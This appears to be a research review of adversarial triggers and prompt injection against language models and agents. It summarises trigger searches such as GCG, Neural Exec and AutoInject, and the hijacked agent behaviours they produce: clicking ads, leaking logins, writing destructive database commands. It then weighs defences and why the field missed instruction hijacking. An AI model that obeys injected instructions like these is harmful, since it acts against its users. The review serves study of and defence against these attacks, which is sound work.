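Here a is a payload, and F(a) is the model's response to a alone. S(t, a) is the full prompt of an application, with the payload and its trigger t in the middle of a document. E averages over many payloads, applications and documents. As in adversarial reprogramming, the target changes with the input, so the model still has to read the payload and act on it.

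The search, a version of GCG, combined payloads drawn from about 50,000 instructions with prompts for tasks such as translation, summarising and documenting code. The team built a separate trigger for each of four open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenChat 3.5, and tested it on 100 new combinations of prompt and payload. The average success rate was 91 per cent, at least twice that of the best of 12 handwritten triggers. Cases where the model carried out both the payload and its original task counted as successes. The figures depend partly on Mixtral, one of the four targets, because it also judged whether each attack had succeeded.

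An injected document may never reach the model, because many applications split documents into chunks and pass on only those most relevant to the user's question. Pasquini and colleagues therefore excluded line breaks, where software often splits a text, and favoured triggers that hardly changed how an embedding model represented the surrounding passage. In a simulation with chunks of 500 characters, the complete trigger and payload reached the model about 80 per cent of the time. The simulation did not test whether the model then obeyed.

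*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack via HTML Accessibility Tree* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) demonstrated a similar attack on web agents, which are programs that operate a browser for a user. It used GCG to find triggers that could be put in a web page's code. The triggers made an agent running on Llama 3.1 click on advertisements or give away login details.

### Choosing the exact output

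In *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, Liang, Li and Yu (2024) tried to build a trigger that would make a model output any text the attacker chose, word for word. That text, the payload, sits between two parts of the trigger. They trained the trigger on 5,000 examples that placed it at random points in users' messages. The target outputs included wrong answers, irrelevant responses, and text from unrelated conversations. Half the examples used JSON, a format that other programs can read.

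On 800 new examples, Qwen-2 7B produced exactly the chosen text 67.8 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 54.1 per cent. A handwritten order to ignore other instructions and output the text succeeded about 12 per cent of the time on both models. The team tried only one such order, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. Nearly all of the handwritten order's successes were in JSON, perhaps because models tend to reuse an answer already in the required format.

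Earlier attackers needed a new search for each sentence they wanted to force a chatbot to write. With this method, an attacker can search once and then change the sentence. But the attacker controls only the output, whereas the trigger from *Neural Exec* can also impose a task. Exact control of the output matters most when another program acts on it. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for customers' contact details, but the model writes a database command that erases customers' last names.

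Universal triggers can also still serve the weakest goal, causing any error. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, looked for phrases that make a model less useful at almost everything. For each instruction x, they noted the first token y that the model would normally output, and scored a phrase z by

r = ln p(y | x) − ln p(y | x, z)

If the phrase lowers the token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, r is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. A second model learned to propose phrases with high r, and the team added the best one to every question in nine benchmarks. Across four open models, benchmark scores fell by an average of 40.2 percentage points. Triggers from the 2019 method had almost no effect. Those from GCG lowered scores by 24.3 points, but GCG was designed to obtain harmful replies, not to spoil ordinary ones. An attacker could put such a phrase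 in a document, but this would not be prompt injection because the phrase need not contain an instruction.

### Transfer depends on the model and its training

The developers of GCG reported that its suffixes transferred to commercial chat models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this claim on 13 open models. They repeated the search to build three suffixes from each of three of the original sets of source models, then measured how much the suffixes raised the share of harmful replies. Some suffixes worked on other models, such as MPT-7B and Guanaco 7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero.

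These last three models had learned from preferences, which makes a model more likely to give the better of several possible replies. Others in the study had only learned to imitate example replies, including refusals. Imitation made models look safe without making them hard to attack. Meade and colleagues trained a plain Llama 2 7B to imitate replies from the preference-trained chat version. On five sets of harmful requests, the imitating model gave harmful replies 0.2 per cent of the time and the chat version never did. But a search for triggers found effective ones against the imitating model within the first few steps, while the chat version was much harder to attack.

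The preference-trained models came from only three families, and their developers may also have trained them more thoroughly in other ways. The search itself was unreliable. After up to 24 hours of searching on Llama 2 13B, two of the three resulting triggers produced no harmful replies to the test requests on that same model. A failed search is weak evidence of robustness, as Carlini and colleagues had found with earlier methods, and Meade and colleagues did not claim that transferable triggers don't exist.

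Meade and colleagues' results are compatible with the original ones, since they too found transfer to GPT-3.5 but little to GPT-4. The original figures counted an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked, which is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve. Meade and colleagues averaged over triggers, which is closer to what one trigger typically does.

Injection triggers transfer unevenly too. The table shows how often Liang and colleagues' triggers produced exactly the chosen text on related models.

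| Model | Trigger from the search | Handwritten order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B (used in the search) | 67.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 48.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in the search) | 54.1% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3% | 11.0% |

The Qwen trigger worked much better on a newer model of the same size than on a larger model of the same generation. In *Neural Exec*, a trigger built for OpenChat 3.5 from a random starting point did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three other models. Starting the search from a handwritten trigger made the resulting trigger slightly less effective on its target model but improved its transfer to other models.

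Lessons from the searches also carried over. The team found features that many of the triggers shared and used them to write a new trigger by hand. It succeeded about five times as often on GPT-4 as earlier handwritten triggers, although the team had no access to that model's gradients.

### How suffixes affect the model

Shortcuts in the training data explained why adding the word "nobody" fooled several entailment models. For chat models, researchers have instead looked for explanations in the values computed inside the model, mostly by studying GCG suffixes used as jailbreaks.

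Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, built 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. For each model, they computed a refusal direction v, the difference between its average internal values for harmful and harmless requests. They then measured a suffix's push away from refusal:

push = h · v − h′ · v

Here h and h′ are the model's internal values for a request without and with the suffix. If v is (1, 0) and the suffix moves these values from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the push is 3 − 1 = 2 and the sideways movement is 1. Suffixes that transferred to other requests or models usually had a strong push, while the sideways movement mattered less. The similarity between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

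This explains little about the many prompt injections that ask for ordinary actions, which the model may not tend to refuse.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how a suffix influences the model's reply. Chat software puts a few marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. When they blocked these markers' attention to the suffix, the attack nearly always failed. When they copied the attention outputs at the markers from a successful attack into a failed one, the failed attack usually succeeded.

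To measure the suffix's influence on the last marker, they used

D = (s · y) / ‖y‖²

where y is the total output of an attention layer at that marker and s is the part that comes from the suffix. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else (1, −1), y is (4, 0). D is then 12/16, or 0.75, for the suffix, and 0.25 for the rest. In the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times as much influence as other kinds of suffix, and the harmful request itself had very little. The more requests a suffix worked on, the stronger its influence tended to be.

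The comparison included handwritten orders to cooperate, which are much closer to a typical prompt injection, and their influence was not unusually high. Ben-Tov and colleagues at least halved the success of GCG suffixes by suppressing the suffixes' strong influence, with little harm to the model's normal performance. This defence would probably be less effective against a readable instruction, which doesn't seem to need such strong influence to work.

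### Reinforcement learning instead of the target's gradients

Methods that search for jailbreak prompts carry over poorly to prompt injection against agents, which are programs in which a model can use tools such as e-mail. A jailbreak search can aim for a reply that begins with "Sure", but an injection may succeed only if the agent sends an e-mail to one particular address, and a cooperative opening does not make it choose that address. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and most random attempts fail, so the search has little to guide it.

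Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trained a small model to write suffixes for injections, much as the Reverse Dialogue Generator had learned to write messages for a chatbot in 2019. Their method, AutoInject, needs no gradients from the target. It gives each suffix the reward

R = α·A + β·U + γ·C

A is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, and U is 1 if it also completed the user's task. C comes from another model, GPT-4o mini, which estimates the probability that the new suffix is better than the best one so far. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Without C, a group of failed suffixes would often have identical rewards, and the small model could not learn which was closest to working. If C is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three failures, training makes the small model more likely to produce suffixes like the third and less likely to produce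 suffixes like the first.

The team tested AutoInject on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading material that contains injections. AutoInject added its suffix to a readable instruction and could make up to 260 attempts for each pair of user task and attacker's goal.

| Model | Best of six handwritten templates | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
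| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

Some of AutoInject's advantage over the templates comes from having so many attempts. But it also outperformed several other automated attacks with similar query limits, including GCG.

The agents often also did what the user asked, so the user might not notice the attack. GPT-5 nano completed the user's task 90.2 per cent of the time under attack, compared with 80.4 per cent without one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for completing the task, though trying many suffixes and keeping the best would also raise the figure. An outside attacker would rarely know whether the user's task had succeeded, and might not know whether the injection had worked. They could train on a substitute system instead, and the team found that some suffixes transferred to other tasks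 and models.

### Old defences against readable instructions

A perplexity filter may catch triggers like those from *Neural Exec*, which are mostly strings of unrelated tokens, but it is less likely to catch a sentence asking an assistant to forward an e-mail, because that is ordinary English. An attacker can write such a sentence by hand, without the search that Song and colleagues needed to produce fluent text.

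Input cleaning works well when the unwanted text has a recognisable form, such as an invisible character, but instructions have no fixed form. A developer who blocks known trigger phrases could still miss others, since two equally effective triggers of the same length that Pasquini and colleagues built for the same model shared only 5 per cent of their tokens. Removing the tags that mark the start of an instruction did not solve the problem either. When the team banned exact copies of these tags from its search, the search found approximate copies that served the same purpose. The team recommends that developers represent the tags with special tokens, which would make such copies harder to produce. PISanitizer did better, stopping most of the planted commands in Geng and colleagues' test.

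Adversarial training has carried over best, but as before, models trained this way still fail against some attacks. SecAlign++ stopped even more of those planted commands. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained to resist injections, blocked the handwritten templates in Chen and colleagues' test, but AutoInject still succeeded 21.88 per cent of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found the same problem with HotFlip. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues argue that developers should test defences against attackers who know how the defences work and adapt to them.

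### Ranking instructions by source

Eric Wallace, who led the 2019 work on universal triggers, later worked on a defence at OpenAI. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), he and his colleagues trained a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's, then text from tools and outside sources such as web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher ones. When a training example contained a conflicting instruction, the model learned to reply as if that instruction were absent. The trained model became more resistant to injections, including kinds not in its training data.

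The hierarchy defines how a model should respond when instructions conflict, which gives adversarial training the equivalent of a correct label. But the model only learns to follow the ranking, and no separate mechanism enforces it, as one does in the protection against SQL injection. The near-copies of tags in *Neural Exec* show how an attacker might make outside text appear to have a higher rank.

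Some conflicts are also hard to recognise. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on a list in an e-mail, the instructions in that e-mail are part of the user's request, and the model has to judge which of them the user would accept. The ranking does not help against planted false statements, because they contain no instruction to rank.

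## Why the field did not foresee instruction hijacking

When Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, researchers had been attacking neural text systems for about six years, but few seem to have tried telling a model to do something else. This may be because almost no models could obey such a request. The field's definition of an attack may also have excluded such requests, or the idea may have belonged to a different field.

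The researchers seem to have written little about this since, so the evidence is mostly what people published at the time. Those publications show what their authors covered, but we can only infer why they left something out.

### The two years that count

The classifiers, translators and reading-comprehension models of the late 2010s did not take their tasks from their input, so researchers could not have demonstrated prompt injection on them. GPT-2 did take its task from its input to some extent, but it rarely followed the injected commands in Sandoval and colleagues' test.

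*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* changed that in May 2020. It was OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a model that could often do a task after reading a description or a few examples of it. Preamble wrote to OpenAI about two years later, so the fair test of whether the field foresaw instruction hijacking is what people published in between.

Even two years may overstate the time researchers had, because OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 and those without access could not try an attack. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a discussion about the model, lists how to allocate access among its open questions. But people assessing the risks of such models had reason to consider hostile text in the input, whether or not they could test it.

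### What the risk assessments covered

The GPT-3 paper has a section on misuse, which lists harms such as misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays. The researchers had monitored forums where people discuss malware and computer fraud. They found much discussion of misuse after the release of GPT-2, but little experimentation and no successful misuse since. In all their examples, the attacker uses the model to produce text, and the victim is someone else who reads the text or is harmed by it. The section does not mention attackers who write text for someone else's model to read.

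Elsewhere the paper suggests that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal than as making predictions. Indirect prompt injection can make such an assistant act against its user. The paper presents its point about actions as a limitation of training a model only to predict text, not as a security problem.

The 2021 discussion of GPT-3 also treated the attacker as a user of the model. One of its questions was whether to worry more about businesses generating cheap spam or about states generating disinformation.

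*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report on models that developers adapt to many tasks, covers several attacks on the models themselves in its discussion of security, namely small perturbations, universal triggers, poisoned training data and adversarial reprogramming. These are older attacks applied to newer models, and none consists of a plain instruction from an outsider.

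The report defines misuse as using a model for its intended purpose, such as generating language, to cause harm. It defines security problems as attackers exploiting "unintentional abilities or vulnerabilities". Prompt injection doesn't fit the security definition well because it exploits an ability that developers want, following instructions. It doesn't fit the misuse definition well either, because in indirect prompt injection the attacker is not the person using the model. Falling between the two topics may have made the attack easier to miss, but this is only a guess.

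Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, compared a foundation model to an operating system that many applications share. Three of their ten problems concern attackers who corrupt a model's behaviour. A poisoning attack interferes with training, an evasion attack alters the input of the finished model, and a backdoor attack does both. A planted instruction alters the input, so it would count as evasion. But the authors use "foundation model" and "encoder" interchangeably, and an encoder only turns an input into numbers for another program, such as a classifier, to use. They name GPT as an example of a foundation model, but they explain language models using BERT. An encoder does not follow instructions in its input, so anyone who thought of language models as encoders had little reason to worry about instructions planted in a document.

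The lack of suitable models therefore explains why the field did not discuss instruction hijacking before 2020, but not why these documents omit it. Their authors knew about GPT-3 and were looking for dangers. They seem to have missed this one mainly because they saw the attacker as the model's user, or saw the model as a component that could only make errors.

### The rule of small changes

Researchers who studied adversarial examples had adopted a rule from image recognition that an attacker should make only small changes to an input, ideally too small to notice. Adding a paragraph that tells a model to ignore its instructions breaks that rule.

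Two years before GPT-3, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised the assumptions behind much of this research in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found well over fifty papers on defences, mostly for image classifiers, which assumed that the attacker receives an ordinary input, may change it by no more than a small amount ε, and wins if the classifier makes an error. They then looked for real situations in which someone would want to fool a model, and sorted them by what the attacker could send.

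| What the attacker can send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can notice | No convincing case found |
| A given input with visible changes that preserve its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine | A television advert that secretly gives a command to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still has to work |
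| Anything at all | An image or object used to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition |

The first row describes the case closest to the field's standard rule. Gilmer and colleagues argued that an attacker may benefit from subtlety but will make a visible change if an invisible one cannot succeed.

Prompt injection would fit the fourth row, because the attacker can write any text that contains the request. The scheme therefore had a category for the attack in 2018, although it was designed with classifiers in mind.

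Many researchers working on text kept the old rule that adversarial examples should be invisible to human eyes, which Wang and colleagues called a basic assumption in their 2019 survey. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* sorted attacks by whether they tried to preserve a text's appearance or its meaning. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), which appeared two months before Preamble's report, still described the changes as "subtle enough to evade human detection".

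The rule may have been popular partly because it was convenient. A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that researchers liked small perturbations because one short equation defines them and they can be studied without knowledge of the application. No comparable equation defines a persuasive instruction. The post is one person's opinion and concerns adversarial examples in general, but it fits the record.

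In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (October 2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues repeated much of Gilmer's criticism for text, a month after prompt injection became public. They argued that someone who posts abuse online wants readers to understand it and the filter to miss it, and does not care whether the edits are visible. They recommended judging attacks first by whether they fool the filter, keep the harmful meaning and need few queries, and only then by how small or fluent the changes are.

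The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because several well-known attacks broke it. In 2017, Jia and Liang added an entire sentence to a paragraph, and universal triggers were usually conspicuous nonsense. Some prompt injections would also have satisfied the rule. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), another survey, recommended changes that readers do not notice, that preserve grammar and meaning, and that leave the correct output the same. A hidden line telling a model to approve a job applicant is grammatical, the recruiter cannot see it, and it changes neither the applicant's qualifications nor the correct decision.

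### Sorting attacks by form and scoring them by error

If researchers had thought of instructions as a kind of attack, surveys of the field would probably have included them. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, reviewed attacks on machine learning in general, while Wang and colleagues and Huq and Pervin reviewed attacks on text. None of their classifications has a category for instructions hidden in data. The table shows the closest category in each.

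| Survey | How it classifies attacks | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2018 | By the attacker's knowledge and goal, and the limit on changes | Adversarial reprogramming, as a related topic |
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | By the attacker's knowledge and goal, the unit of text edited, and the task | Adding a sentence |
| Huq and Pervin, 2020 | By the attacker's knowledge and goal, and the unit of text edited | Inserting a sentence |

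The surveys of text attacks had a category for added sentences, but they defined it by the size of the edit rather than by what the sentence did, so a false statement and a command would both have gone into it. Huq and Pervin remarked that sentence-level attackers had generally inserted new sentences and that nobody had explored any other approach. They meant other ways to edit a text, not other things an inserted sentence might do.

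Li and colleagues came closer to foreseeing instruction hijacking when they described reprogramming, in which an attacker could make a model do a new task. They presented it as a combination of adversarial attack and transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model for another purpose. Their example was Elsayed and colleagues' image classifier, which did not suggest that ordinary language could have a similar effect.

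The usual measures of success also made it hard to notice that a model had switched tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers generally judged an attack by the model's accuracy or error rate. If a user's request made a translation program write a pirate poem, its BLEU score would be close to zero, but so would the score for gibberish. Someone who recorded only the score could not tell that the program had changed tasks.

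Gilmer and colleagues assumed that an attacker succeeds by causing a wrong label, but added that if the attacker could reach the same goal more easily without one, research on adversarial examples might be missing something important about the system's security. This caveat describes prompt injection well, although they illustrated it with a road sign.

Four years later, Chen, Gao and colleagues still defined a successful attack as one that makes a classifier give a wrong label. They wrote that they were considering text classification "without loss of generality", meaning that the same reasoning should apply to other tasks. It does not apply to prompt injection, because there the attacker gives the model a different task, which is impossible with a classifier.

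The way researchers scored attacks explains only part of the oversight, because they had other measures too. Tianxing He and James Glass had tried to force exact sentences from chatbots, and Wallace and colleagues had counted how often GPT-2 wrote racist text. But in both cases the researchers chose the output in advance and searched for inputs that would produce it.

### Testing models rather than protecting products

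Security was not the main goal for many of these researchers. Chen, Gao and colleagues distinguished four uses of adversarial texts: revealing security problems, measuring how well a model handles unfamiliar input, helping explain its decisions, and providing extra training data. They argued that most earlier papers mixed these purposes and claimed to address security while testing tasks such as sentiment analysis, where an attacker would often have little to gain.

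Wallace and colleagues presented universal triggers as a security threat, but they also valued them as a way to discover a model's general habits, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. An instruction to print a phrase would have revealed much less about such habits.

The 47 papers on text in Wang and colleagues' survey also suggest that protecting products was not the main aim. Of these, 43 were about attacks, three were about testing and verification, and one was about defence. This is weak evidence, because people in any area of security may need to find attacks before they can prevent them.

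Some researchers did study real products. Hosseini and colleagues attacked Google's toxicity detector in 2017, and Wallace, Stern and Song attacked commercial translators in 2020. Those products could only score or translate, so more attention to security would not by itself have led researchers to prompt injection before GPT-3. That attention might have helped afterwards, since someone examining a GPT-3 application would have had to consider who could put text into its prompt.

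### Searching instead of asking

Most attacks on text in these years searched for input that a model would handle wrongly. Researchers who expected a model's weaknesses to lie in strange combinations of words had little reason to write a polite request. The published papers cannot confirm that anyone reasoned this way, but they show that researchers seldom compared their searches with simpler methods.

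Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of a stop sign. In many papers, an attacker puts carefully designed markings on the sign to confuse a self-driving car. Making these markings takes expertise, and they may fail on a different model or in different light. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it always stops the car from seeing the sign. Gilmer and colleagues advised considering how much effort an attack takes and whether a real attacker would prefer another method.

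Chen, Gao and colleagues tested a simpler method for text. Their program, ROCKET, imitates tricks that people use online. It first adds harmless words at the beginning or end of a text, then picks words at random and inserts a space or symbol, deletes a letter, swaps two letters or replaces one. It repeats this until the classifier's label changes or the program reaches a limit. The only information it needs from the classifier is the label.

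On tweets containing hate speech or other offensive language, ROCKET, a simple method, succeeded 72.4 per cent of the time with an average of 18.5 queries. TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time with 78.5 queries. DeepWordBug, an older program that edits characters, did better than ROCKET on the same tweets, reaching 85.4 per cent at its strongest setting. On spam e-mail, none of the methods succeeded more than 2.2 per cent of the time.

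ROCKET needs no gradients or language model, but it still searches for text that a classifier mislabels. Even researchers who argued for simple, realistic attacks in the autumn of 2022 were looking for model errors. People who worked on voice assistants were more familiar with the idea that an attacker could succeed because a model understood the text correctly.

### Commands from a loudspeaker

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, pointed out that anyone who can make a sound near a phone can speak to its assistant. An attacker could put a command in a popular online video or play it over the loudspeakers at an event. The phone might then post its owner's location, switch off its connections or open a malicious web page. In their slides, Carlini and colleagues gave the example of a command to text an expensive number, and asked whether attackers might one day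 use voice commands to make payments.

Other researchers had already shown that malicious apps could control smartphones by playing audible commands. Those attacks closely resemble prompt injection, since an outsider gives a plain instruction and the device carries it out. Carlini's team turned to the different problem of concealment. An owner who hears a strange command can cancel it, so the team tried to make commands that a phone would recognize but a person would not understand.

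The researchers started with a normal spoken command and removed sound features that people use but speech recognition probably does not. If a phone failed to understand the altered command, they restored some of the quality, and if people could still understand it, they degraded it further. This black-box method needs only the recogniser's output. The table shows how often two phones and a group of online workers understood each command, with background noise in the phone tests.

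| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

People understood the garbled version of the last command better than the phones did, so it was not hidden. The attack also failed from more than 3.5 metres away. However, when the team had full knowledge of a speech recogniser, they produced commands that people could not understand.

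Researchers described the attack as a search for a sound that people would not recognise as speech but that the recogniser would transcribe as a command. This is a targeted attack in which the target output is a command instead of a label. The recogniser's error is to transcribe as words what people take for noise. The assistant then carries out the command, as its developers designed it to do, and prompt injection exploits this second step.

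In later work on voice attacks, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) used similar language, describing "the injection of hidden commands" in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*. But these attacks used a channel meant for commands. The closest equivalent for a text model is a stranger typing into someone else's chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the command arrives in what is supposed to be data. Web programmers knew this confusion of data and commands from SQL injection, but voice assistants of the time mostly avoided it because they did not read documents and act on them.

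The fields were not completely separate. Wang and colleagues mentioned attacks on audio control systems at the start of their survey of text, Gilmer and colleagues discussed hidden voice commands at length, and Carlini himself later worked on attacks against chat models. But Wang, Gilmer and their colleagues treated the audio attacks as adversarial examples, inputs that a model misinterprets. Language researchers seem to have known about the audio attacks but focused on how difficult it was to fool the recogniser rather than on the danger of an assistant that obeys anyone who can reach it.

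The defences were more relevant to prompt injection than the attack was. Carlini and colleagues considered having the phone notify its owner whenever it accepted a command, and having it ask for a spoken response before carrying the command out. Either would work against a clearly spoken command as well as a garbled one. They also trained a detector that recognised their hidden commands with 99.8 per cent accuracy, but it relied on distortion that an ordinary voice would not have.

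### Warnings that came close

Three warnings from 2018 and 2019 each described part of the later attack. Elsayed and colleagues described the harm, warning that attackers might turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots, but they expected the attacker to use a specially prepared image or sound. Gilmer and colleagues considered attackers who could send any input, and Ian Goodfellow was an author of both papers. Combining the two ideas would have given something close to prompt injection, but in 2018 there was hardly any model to try it on.

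In 2019, Wallace and colleagues described how indirect prompt injection would later reach its victims. They wrote that search engines and home assistants answer questions from web pages, so an attacker could alter a page to produce malicious or vulgar answers. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated much the same situation with Bing Chat in 2023. Wallace's attacker planted a false answer because the model could only copy text from the page. If the model had been able to act on that text, the attacker could have written an instruction instead.

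The third warning came from OpenAI. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained the company's decision to release GPT-2 in stages. They divided possible attackers into three groups by skill and resources, and wrote that even people with little skill could do harm, as when users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Because GPT-2 was a finished model, they thought users were unlikely to corrupt its training data in the same way, but that it was at higher risk of "malicious prompts and context forcing". They wrote that developers of future products would have to plan for malicious users.

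Unlike most researchers at the time, Solaiman and colleagues were thinking of unskilled people who attack a language model by writing to it. But they did not explain "context forcing" or give an example of it, and Tay's attackers were its own users, not outsiders who had planted text for it to read. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published the following year, again grouped attackers by skill and resources, but its section on misuse did not mention malicious prompts.
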